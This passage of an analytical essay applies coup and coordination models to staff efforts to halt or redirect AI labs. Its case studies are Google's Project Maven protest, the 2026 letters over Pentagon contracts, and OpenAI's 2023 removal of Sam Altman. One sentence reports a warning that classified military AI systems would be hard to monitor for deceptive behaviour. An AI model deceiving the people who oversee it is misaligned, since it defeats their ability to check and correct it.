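Capozza builds his model on that objection. A small core of plotters waits and acts as soon as the chance of success justifies the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. He argues that this explains why the rate is near one half and has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer.

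If the plotters' chances improve gradually and they move as soon as the chance of success reaches *k*/(*b* + *k*), their attempts will succeed at about that rate. A success rate of one half then implies that *k* and *b* are about equal, which is surprising if failed plotters are executed. Perhaps the plotters value power very highly. They may also overestimate their chances, moving when they believe they have a 90% chance but really have 50%. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

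The study *coups and regimes* also assumes that expected success determines whether people attempt a coup. It statistically models the decision to attempt and the outcome together, and finds that regime type affects the likelihood of an attempt through the regime's internal balance of power. If that is right, attempts happen mostly in years when the incumbent looks unusually weak, so estimates of incumbent strength from those years can't safely be applied to years without attempts.

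Insiders at a lab risk much less than soldiers, so they should act at worse odds. If *k* is a third of *b*, they should act even at a 25% chance of success. The global game predicts that a low *k* makes any given leadership easier to beat, but a low *k* also encourages attempts against leaderships that are harder to beat. A long list of failed petitions would therefore be weak evidence that staff are powerless, since petitioners risk so little that they can try when the odds are poor.

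### People in pivotal positions

Baker and colleagues count everyone equally, but Capozza's model gives each person a pivotal weight based on their arms, command and proximity to the centre of power. People without these add nothing, so even a large mob of them doesn't amount to a small coup. Capozza says his model explains why plotters with the least firepower succeed most often, which would be strange if coups were battles.

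His claim about numbers is probably too strong. The crowd around the White House in Moscow had no command and few arms, but it made the order to attack much harder to give. In a lab, numbers also have a direct effect, because a company can't serve its customers if most of its staff leave. Still, θ makes more sense as a weighted share of staff than as a share of headcount, because five people who keep a training cluster running may be able to stop a model's development for a week, which five hundred salespeople could not do.

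Pivotal people also have to consider what the plotters will do to them. Suppose the plotters, if they win, will purge anyone who stayed neutral, at a loss of *v* to that person. Staying out then has an expected payoff below 0, and the chance of success at which joining becomes worthwhile falls from *k*/(*b* + *k*) to *k*/(*b* + *v* + *k*). With *b* = 1, *k* = 4 and *v* = 3, it drops from 0.8 to 0.5. In the global game, the strength of the strongest incumbent who can fall rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A reputation for savagery thus helps plotters by making neutrality dangerous, and Capozza argues that waverers will rush to join instead of waiting.

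Beyond a point the effect reverses, because people don't want to bring such rulers to power, which lowers *b*. If *b* in the example fell by 3, the bar would be back at 0.8. Capozza also reasons that purges harm the purger, and that extreme terror leaves nothing worth taking, so nobody attempts a coup. In his model, selective terror protects regimes but indiscriminate terror brings them down, presumably because people have a reason to stay loyal if loyalty keeps them safe.

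Officers who join a winning coup may not be safe either. Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that leaders who come to power in a coup have an unusually good chance to dismiss the people who put them there, since few officers will support a second coup so soon. Goldring and Matthews (2023) argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that such leaders choose which colleagues to purge based on the costs and benefits of removing them. An officer who foresees this should discount any promised reward, which lowers *b* for the powerful people a plotter most needs.

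### When strength encourages free riding

In Capozza's model, waverers hurry to join because bystanders suffer, but powerful people may do nothing when bystanders are safe and share the benefits. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) starts from the puzzle that dictators often take power from their own supporters even when those supporters are strong enough to resist.

Free riding is one explanation. Suppose ten ministers would each gain 3 if a dictator's power grab failed, whether or not they opposed it, and would each lose 1 by opposing it. If all ten must resist for it to fail, a minister who expects the other nine to resist gets 2 by joining them and 0 by staying quiet. If any four are enough, a minister who expects four others to resist gets 3 by staying quiet and only 2 by joining. The second group is stronger but has more trouble resisting, because it has to settle which four will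 take the risk.

Researchers at a lab are closer to the ministers than to Capozza's officers, because nobody purges an engineer for staying neutral during a successful campaign to delay a release. If a dozen senior researchers could each credibly threaten to leave, and any three departures would stop the project, all twelve might wait for somebody else to act. Making it less risky to speak up would help, and so would agreeing on which three will act.

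### How leaders protect themselves

Leaders engage in coup-proofing when they make it harder for insiders to remove them, for example by creating rival security forces or promoting loyal officers. Baker and colleagues found that coup-proofing is associated with weaker incumbents, not stronger ones as one would expect. In their simulation, a one-standard-deviation increase in coup-proofing goes with about 15% more successful coups and 12% fewer failed ones. They suggest that this is because governments adopt coup-proofing when they are already in danger.

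Sudduth points out a problem with that explanation, since purging rivals who are ready to strike may provoke them to strike at once. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken over key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

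In Sudduth's model, the elite compare their chance of a successful coup today with the chance they will have after a purge. If they have a 20% chance now and expect 40% later, a purge can halve their later chance without provoking a coup, because they are no worse off waiting. If they have 40% now and expect the same later, any purge gives them a reason to attempt a coup immediately. Leaders should therefore purge when the threat is temporarily low. Sudduth tested this on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 and reports strong support. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) similarly treats timing as essential when dictators set their security forces against one another.

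The two accounts are consistent if leaders in chronic danger wait for a safe month to act. For a lab, the obvious safe month is the one after a failed attempt, when the dissenters are demoralised and some have left. The leadership could then replace doubters or change the voting rules with little resistance. People deciding whether to join should include this risk in *k*, since if they fail they may lose the chance to try again as well as their jobs.

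Leaders can also make it harder or riskier to join an attempt while people are still deciding. In Lukyanov's model, the incumbent knows θ and can spend resources to do this. A government might put more police on the streets, and a company might warn staff that signing a letter is a breach of contract. Because the step takes resources, it reveals that the incumbent is moderately strong. An incumbent on the verge of collapse wouldn't find it worthwhile, and a very strong one wouldn't need it.

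Signalling can have a large effect. Suppose that *b* and *k* are both 0.5, so that without signalling every incumbent with θ up to 0.5 falls. In one equilibrium, where people's private estimates of θ are off by up to 0.1, incumbents with θ between 0.08 and about 0.25 accept a lower payoff to raise the attackers' expected cost from 0.5 to 0.9, and nobody attacks them. Incumbents above 0.25 do nothing and also survive, because people who see no crackdown can't tell a strong incumbent from a hopeless one, and few of them attack. Only incumbents below 0.08 fall. The model has many other equilibria, so these numbers illustrate how signalling works but aren't a prediction of how large its effect would be.

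Lukyanov also warns that a crackdown can be a "signal of fear" that invites more attacks, citing work on authoritarian governments whose heavy security revealed their vulnerability. But in the equilibria he solves, a crackdown always ends the attack and harms the leader through its cost. The fear argument is plausible, but his mathematics doesn't establish it. A lab's staff might take a sudden round of retention bonuses as a sign that its leaders are vulnerable or that a revolt would fail.

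### What people learn from public events

Shared beliefs about the incumbent drop out of the formula in the limit of very precise private estimates, but they matter when private estimates are rough. For example, when *b* = *k* and private estimates are about as noisy as those in Baker and colleagues' simplest fit, a shared belief that θ averages 0.5 means that the strongest incumbent who can fall also has a θ of 0.5. If a public event lowers the shared average to 0, the strongest incumbent who can fall has a θ of about 0.78, although no incumbent has changed. This happens because people think the leadership is weaker and know that everyone else has seen the same event.

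Popular protest may be an event of this kind. In Casper and Tyson's (2014) model, elites learn about the leader from protests before deciding whether to attempt a coup. Little (2017) also treats coups as a coordination problem and, according to Baker and colleagues, emphasizes beliefs about how durable the regime is and what others will do. Baker and colleagues estimate that coup attempts are more common after years with more protests. They attribute this to protests increasing the gain from a coup, but their main estimates assume that protests affect attempts only in that way, so the result is equally compatible with elites learning from protests that the leader is weak.

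If the shared information becomes much more precise than what people know privately, the model no longer predicts a single outcome, and both outcomes are possible again. This could easily happen in a company, where a leaked memo that every employee reads on the same morning may outweigh their private impressions. Whether they act may then depend on a focal point, such as a respected colleague's resignation that afternoon.

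### Measuring *b*, *k* and θ in a lab

Of the three quantities, *k* is the easiest to observe. Employment contracts, visa rules and share-vesting schedules show much of what a person would lose if dismissed, though not the damage to friendships or reputation. The gain *b* is mostly private. An anonymous survey could indicate how many people want a halt, but not how much each would sacrifice for one.

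Outsiders can only put bounds on θ after the fact. If 30% of the staff refuse to work on a model and the leadership gives way, θ was probably 0.3 or less, and if the leadership doesn't give way, θ was higher. These bounds are uncertain because the leadership may give way for other reasons, and 30% of the staff may hold much more or much less than 30% of the pivotal weight.

Lawful exit fits the model badly. An officer in a coup has to pick a side or hope that neutrality is safe, whereas a researcher can take a job elsewhere. A good outside offer lowers *k*. If *b* is 1, cutting *k* from 4 to 0.25 raises θ* from 0.2 to 0.8. But the same offer lets the people who most want a halt leave before anyone organises one, and those who remain may have a lower *b*, so outside offers could either help or hinder a halt overall.

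Shares in the company complicate *b* in a less obvious way. Suppose a halt would cut the value of Ada's shares by $100,000. She would lose that money whether or not she signed the letter, and her signature is very unlikely to decide whether the halt happens. If Ada is purely self-interested, she should ignore this loss when deciding whether to sign and consider instead the shares she would forfeit if she were dismissed for signing. A director with the deciding vote has to count the loss, because that vote determines whether the halt happens. Ordinary employees probably don't reason so coldly, and many would oppose a halt that made them poorer.

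The timing also differs, because the model has everyone choose at once, while employees can watch a list of signatures grow for days before adding their own. A visible count gives later signatories something close to common knowledge of how much support there is, which should help an attempt that starts well. It can also make an attempt that starts slowly fail, because everyone can see how few people have signed.

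Competitors are the hardest part to fit into the model, because a halt at one lab leaves the others free to continue. If a rival would release a similar system two months later, even a unanimous staff may delay such a system by only two months, and *b* is the value they place on that delay.

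## Google staff and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 Google employees got the company to give up a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google went on developing the same kind of AI for other customers, and another company took over the military work, so the employees halted one use of the technology at one firm. They objected to the military use of the AI, which labelled objects in video, and weren't afraid of losing control of it.

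### From a secret contract to a petition

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, a Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron, revealed Google's role in March 2018. It describes software for detecting vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories. Google had joined in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google without the company's approval. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, calling the deal "red meat to the media". It also reports that Aileen Black, in defence sales, warned that the deal would get out eventually and asked whether Google should announce it on its own terms,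 which Google never did.

Most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract in February 2018, five months after Google signed it, when details began to spread on internal message boards and a mailing list. Around the same time, nine engineers in that division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically isolates a customer's computers. Google needed it for sensitive military work. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, told the engineers he would postpone the feature. Colleagues who knew the story called them the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protests.

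Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended Maven at a company meeting and said the contract was worth only $9 million. Google described the work as "non-offensive" because the software flagged images for a person to review. Greene and others later hosted debates with speakers on both sides.

The protesters wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to pull Google out of Maven and announce that it would never build warfare technology. By early April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, according to a New York Times extract posted by the think tank CNAS. It had nearly 4,000 in May and over 4,000 in June, or roughly 5% of full-time staff. A company spokesman said that most people had signed before Google could explain itself (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*). That may be true,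 but several hundred more signed after the explanation.

About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Gizmodo reported that many had written their reasons for leaving in an internal document that colleagues could read. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, and others mainly to executives who had stopped listening to employees. At that point the campaign seemed to have had little effect on management.

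On 1 June, at a weekly staff meeting, Greene said that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reports that she said the company wouldn't choose Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for it. Six days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

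The staff therefore got about half of each demand. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and it ruled out work on weapons but kept military customers. It isn't clear that the new principles would have prohibited Maven, since Google had insisted all along that software for flagging images was not a weapon.

### Why a petition was enough

The contract had an end date, so Google's leaders could give the protesters most of what they wanted by not renewing it. They didn't have to break an agreement or wait for a rival to make a similar concession. The protesters' letter also went to one man who had the authority to grant its demands.

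Signing carried little risk. Google had long encouraged its employees to speak up, and they had seen it work. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, several engineers threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped with government surveillance, and Hölzle took their side. This history made *k*, the loss from failing, look small and *p*, the chance of success, look large. Staff with marketable skills could also find work elsewhere.

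Employees could also easily follow the campaign. The petition circulated within the company, people argued about it on internal lists, and newspapers reported the number of signatures. An employee who was willing to be the two-thousandth signatory but not the tenth could tell when to join. The nine engineers' refusal to build the air gap probably mattered because it was visible too. BNN Bloomberg's reporters thought the air gap wasn't technically very difficult and that Google could easily have found others to build it, but the engineers' colleagues learned that a refusal could influence a senior executive.

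If 5% of the staff were enough to make Google give way, its incumbent strength on this question (θ) was at most 0.05. This bound is rough, because signing a letter is much less than refusing to work, and bad publicity was hurting Google too. Greene later told staff that she had delayed correcting her $9 million figure because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Even a few hundred signatures can put pressure on a company that worries about leaks.

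### Did Google give up something cheap?

A sceptic could say that management gave up a trivial contract to placate staff. According to Black's emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, or about $10 million a year. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $111 billion.

But Google's executives expected much more. Black wrote that spending on the programme was budgeted to reach $250 million a year, and that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move to the cloud. That plan included JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Maven was also speeding up the security certification that Google needed for other government work, which Black called "priceless". Google dropped its bid for JEDI later in 2018.

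These larger sums overstate the sacrifice. Google lacked certificates that Amazon and Microsoft already had, so it might have struggled to win much of JEDI anyway, and it didn't renounce other defence contracts. The immediate cost seems to have been tiny, while the possible cost was substantial but uncertain. The small immediate cost helps to explain why a petition from 5% of the staff was enough, but not why Google left. Its sales team had spent five months competing for the contract and was planning to expand it, so Google would probably have renewed without the protest.

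### Who took over, and what became of the pledge

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work. In the email, obtained by The Intercept (2019), he added that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this. Walker didn't name the company, but a timeline in Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) identifies it as Palantir, a data-analysis firm with many military customers.

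How much the protesters achieved depends on what they wanted. Those who wanted no part in drone warfare could feel that they had mostly succeeded, although Google still provided cloud computing for the project. But the protest didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI on drone footage, which it continued to do with a different supplier.

Google's managers also learned from the protest. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which has made organising harder (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). If she is right, Google removed some of the channels employees had used to find out what their colleagues thought. In 2020, when staff wrote to Pichai asking Google to stop selling technology to the police, the company refused (Fortune, 2020).

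Google gradually returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (The Next Web). Staff had won that promise through pressure, and it lasted less than seven years. They had no formal say over its removal, and their pressure had ended by the time Google removed it.

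### The letters of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

As Anthropic's deadline approached in late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse the same uses. The signatories saw that they had a coordination problem, and argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only if none knew where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. On 27 February the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47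 from OpenAI (Lee (2026)), and it eventually had nearly a thousand. But knowing what the other company's staff wanted didn't tell anyone what its executives would do, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February.

That deal set off dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Employees may have helped win that concession, but their influence can't be separated from the customers'.

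Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google, tried a different approach. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he reasoned that Google could withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to act and arranged for several senior colleagues to back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

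Turner thought a larger group of potential quitters might fail because Pichai wouldn't need to persuade everyone to stay. He could offer the most senior people retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and if a few accepted, the rest would doubt each other and stay. A plan that relied on one person avoided that problem but depended entirely on Dean. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to resign.

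According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might back out again. The 2018 protest was still making the Pentagon wary eight years later. Turner believes the signatures he collected for the brief added to the hesitation, which is plausible, though he is not a neutral judge.

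On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified deal within hours (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them said that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

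| Letter | Main demand | Highest reported count | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Pichai, 2018 | Leave Maven and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse and made a narrower pledge |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | OpenAI signed in February and Google in April |
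| To Dean, February 2026 | Apply the same limits to Gemini | About 250 | Dean signed the brief, and Google signed the deal |
| To Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | About 1,000 | Google signed within hours |

### Why Google didn't give way again

Google had about 187,000 employees by mid-2025, so a thousand signers made up roughly 0.5% of staff, a tenth of the share in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many staff hadn't heard of the deal or even the letter, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating. The low share therefore doesn't show that the rest approved. Employees also sent the April letter only hours before Google signed the deal, whereas the Maven petition pressured managers for months while the contract was running.

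Employees also had less bargaining power, which Laura Nolan attributes to layoffs, cost-cutting, and managers' belief that AI may be able to replace engineers. Google also had much more to lose by refusing. In 2018 it risked a contract and some future business. By 2026 the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from its customers for refusing, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Even a petition as large as the Maven one might not have been enough to make Google refuse.

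Several people then left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its "moral compass". Turner also left. Dean left in August, but no public information connects his departure with the deal. In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, distinguishes her from the researchers who were leaving AI companies because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Like the Maven protesters, the 2026 protesters mostly worried about how people would use AI, though Turner also warned that classified military systems would be hard to monitor for deceptive behaviour by the AI.

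Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Turner takes this as a sign that the company's internal ethics review can still stop some projects. The review can reject an obvious weapons project, but under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google may never learn what the military does with Gemini.

DeepMind employees in Britain have since sought something more durable than a petition. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that in May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for union recognition covering about 1,000 staff. Google pointed out that the wider workforce hadn't voted. The workers want the weapons pledge restored, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would protect an engineer who acts alone, so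 it would help even someone who doubted that colleagues would follow.

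## The OpenAI board removes Sam Altman, November 2023

At about noon on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors told Sam Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him as chief executive. By Sunday night they had appointed a second interim successor because the first was working to bring Altman back. They had the votes and the legal right to dismiss him, but they had prepared very little for the days after the call.

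Most of the evidence about the directors' planning comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal, testified under oath on 1 October 2025. At the trial in 2026, jurors also heard recorded testimony from two of the other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board.

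The witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to a report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These ties make his criticism of Altman somewhat easier to believe, since he had little to gain from damaging the company.

### Four votes out of six

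OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a removal needed five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left for unrelated reasons, reducing the board to six and the votes needed to four. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would vote against removing Altman, so all four of the others had to agree: Sutskever and the independent directors Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

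Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He objected to calling this "planning" because removal had not been feasible earlier. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The majority against Altman was fragile because all four directors had to agree. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, only three of the six directors would have been left to vote against him, too few to remove him. Weeks later Sutskever and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman, who would have had little reason to expect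 this from his conversation with Sutskever.

### The memo

After Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When later asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "termination". He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

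In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request from internal messages, documents and photographs. It contained the same accusation of a consistent pattern of lying, so it is presumably the same material. The extra pages may be the memo about Brockman, although its length isn't public. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He left OpenAI in 2020, so his memos were probably not part of the dossier.

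Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and some of the claims had passed through several people. The memo alleged, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

He also relied on Murati for a claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. The memo accused Altman of misleading her about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about having an internal safety board review the model. Sutskever didn't ask Kwon, and he admitted in 2025 that he still didn't know whether the review had taken place. His memo suggested other people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether the directors had interviewed them. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the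 people it named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

Murati later supported the claim about the safety review under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she testified Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no". The memo may therefore have been right on this point, but it would have been hard to defend to angry executives, some of whom nobody had consulted.

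### Friday noon to Sunday night

Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix when the directors called. He testified that he was completely shocked and that he warned them a blog post announcing the decision would cause chaos. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes him as telling them, "this is a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop.

OpenAI announced the removal within the hour. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. Murati would be interim chief executive, and the board expected a "seamless transition". Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay on as an executive.

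Brockman resigned a few hours later, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other researchers. At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever defended the dismissal and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to an internal memo to staff, the reason was not malfeasance. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra, a local news site).

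Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and now had his job, but she was also texting him. When he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)). By Sunday she and other executives were pressing for a new board, and she intended to rehire Altman and Brockman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, concludes that the records Murati produced mostly make her own story more confusing. Whatever she privately wanted, the directors had put someone in charge who would not defend their decision.

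The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Sutskever remembers Toner replying, in blunter terms than these, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

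Toner's remark is easier to defend than it sounds. If the directors of a nonprofit can never accept the loss of its company, managers can defeat any decision they dislike by threatening to destroy it. But this defense depends on the work stopping if the company collapsed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered to hire the staff, so the directors could have lost the company without slowing the technology much.

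By Saturday, reporters were writing that the board was discussing Altman's return and had agreed in principle to resign. On Sunday he returned to OpenAI's office for talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The directors instead chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to run the company, after at least two other candidates had reportedly turned them down.

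### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that over the weekend, probably on Saturday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic, who expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. According to press reports at the time, however, Amodei simply refused.

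According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, the merger with Anthropic could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know what the obstacles to it were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they probably involved the two companies' agreements with investors, which is plausible but a guess.

Sutskever and Toner disagree about her part in this. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the merger than he was, and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reports that he named her as the person who suggested it, but he testified that he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner publicly disputed his account after its release. In her testimony she called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult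 options" (Lopatto). She could have thought so without having proposed it or pushed for it. Sutskever's memory of who was keenest is weak evidence, because he was recalling a call from two years earlier that had made him "very unhappy".

They agree that the talks happened, and that matters more for explaining the outcome. One day after the vote, the four directors had not agreed on anyone to run the company, and one of them strongly opposed an option that the other three were willing to explore. The four had formed a majority only for removing Altman.

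### Safety, honesty or management

People have explained the dismissal as a dispute over AI safety, Altman's honesty or how he ran the company. The directors' evidence is mostly about honesty. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which included lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and said the board had "real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal (2026)). Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

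Parts of Sutskever's memo read like a complaint about management. He faulted Altman for telling him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also brought up Amodei's time at OpenAI, when Amodei had wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected those conditions instead of leaving them open. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, so some of his criticism may have been personal.

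Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). An executive can leave people with contradictory impressions by being too agreeable, without meaning to mislead them. That defence is more convincing for the quarrels between executives than for Murati's account of the safety review, in which she says he told her something specific and false.

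The case for safety as the motive is weaker. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, found that the previous board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Shear also denied that the board removed Altman over a disagreement about safety, and said he had its support to keep selling OpenAI's models.

But the directors could have been worried about safety without having a particular safety quarrel with Altman. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the internal safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto). Because the tests were so crude, part-time directors depended on the chief executive to tell them what the company had checked. McCauley expected the stakes for safety to get "a lot higher". The reading that best fits the evidence is that they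 dismissed Altman because they didn't believe him, and that their distrust worried them more than it would have at an ordinary company.

Nobody has produced evidence that the directors ordered or intended to order a halt to training or a delay to any release. The episode therefore shows how an attempt to remove a chief executive can fail, but gives only indirect evidence about attempts to pause a lab's work. To carry out a pause, the directors would have had to rely on many of the same executives and engineers who opposed Altman's removal.

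### The outside review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review and selected the lawyers (OpenAI (2023)). The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, says that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his board seat.

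The review's finding that the board did not have to remove Altman falls well short of clearing him, though many people took it that way. Directors rarely have to dismiss a chief executive, and the review confirmed that these directors were allowed to. It also found that their public statement accurately gave their reasons, and that trust between them and Altman had broken down. The published summary doesn't include a finding on whether he had lied.

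Outsiders have only the summary. The New Yorker reported that no written report was released, although many employees and executives had expected one. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. But they were reviewing the decision to remove Altman, and they had joined the board because that decision was reversed. A finding that Altman had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had been brought in to end.

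The review was more critical of the old board's methods. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever similarly told the lawyers in 2025 that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

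### Moving in November

Sutskever waited a year for the votes to dismiss Altman. Once the directors had those votes, they had reason to rush the dismissal. Two new directors friendly to Altman would have ended their majority, as would the replacement of any one of the four. Altman might also have learned of the memo at any time.

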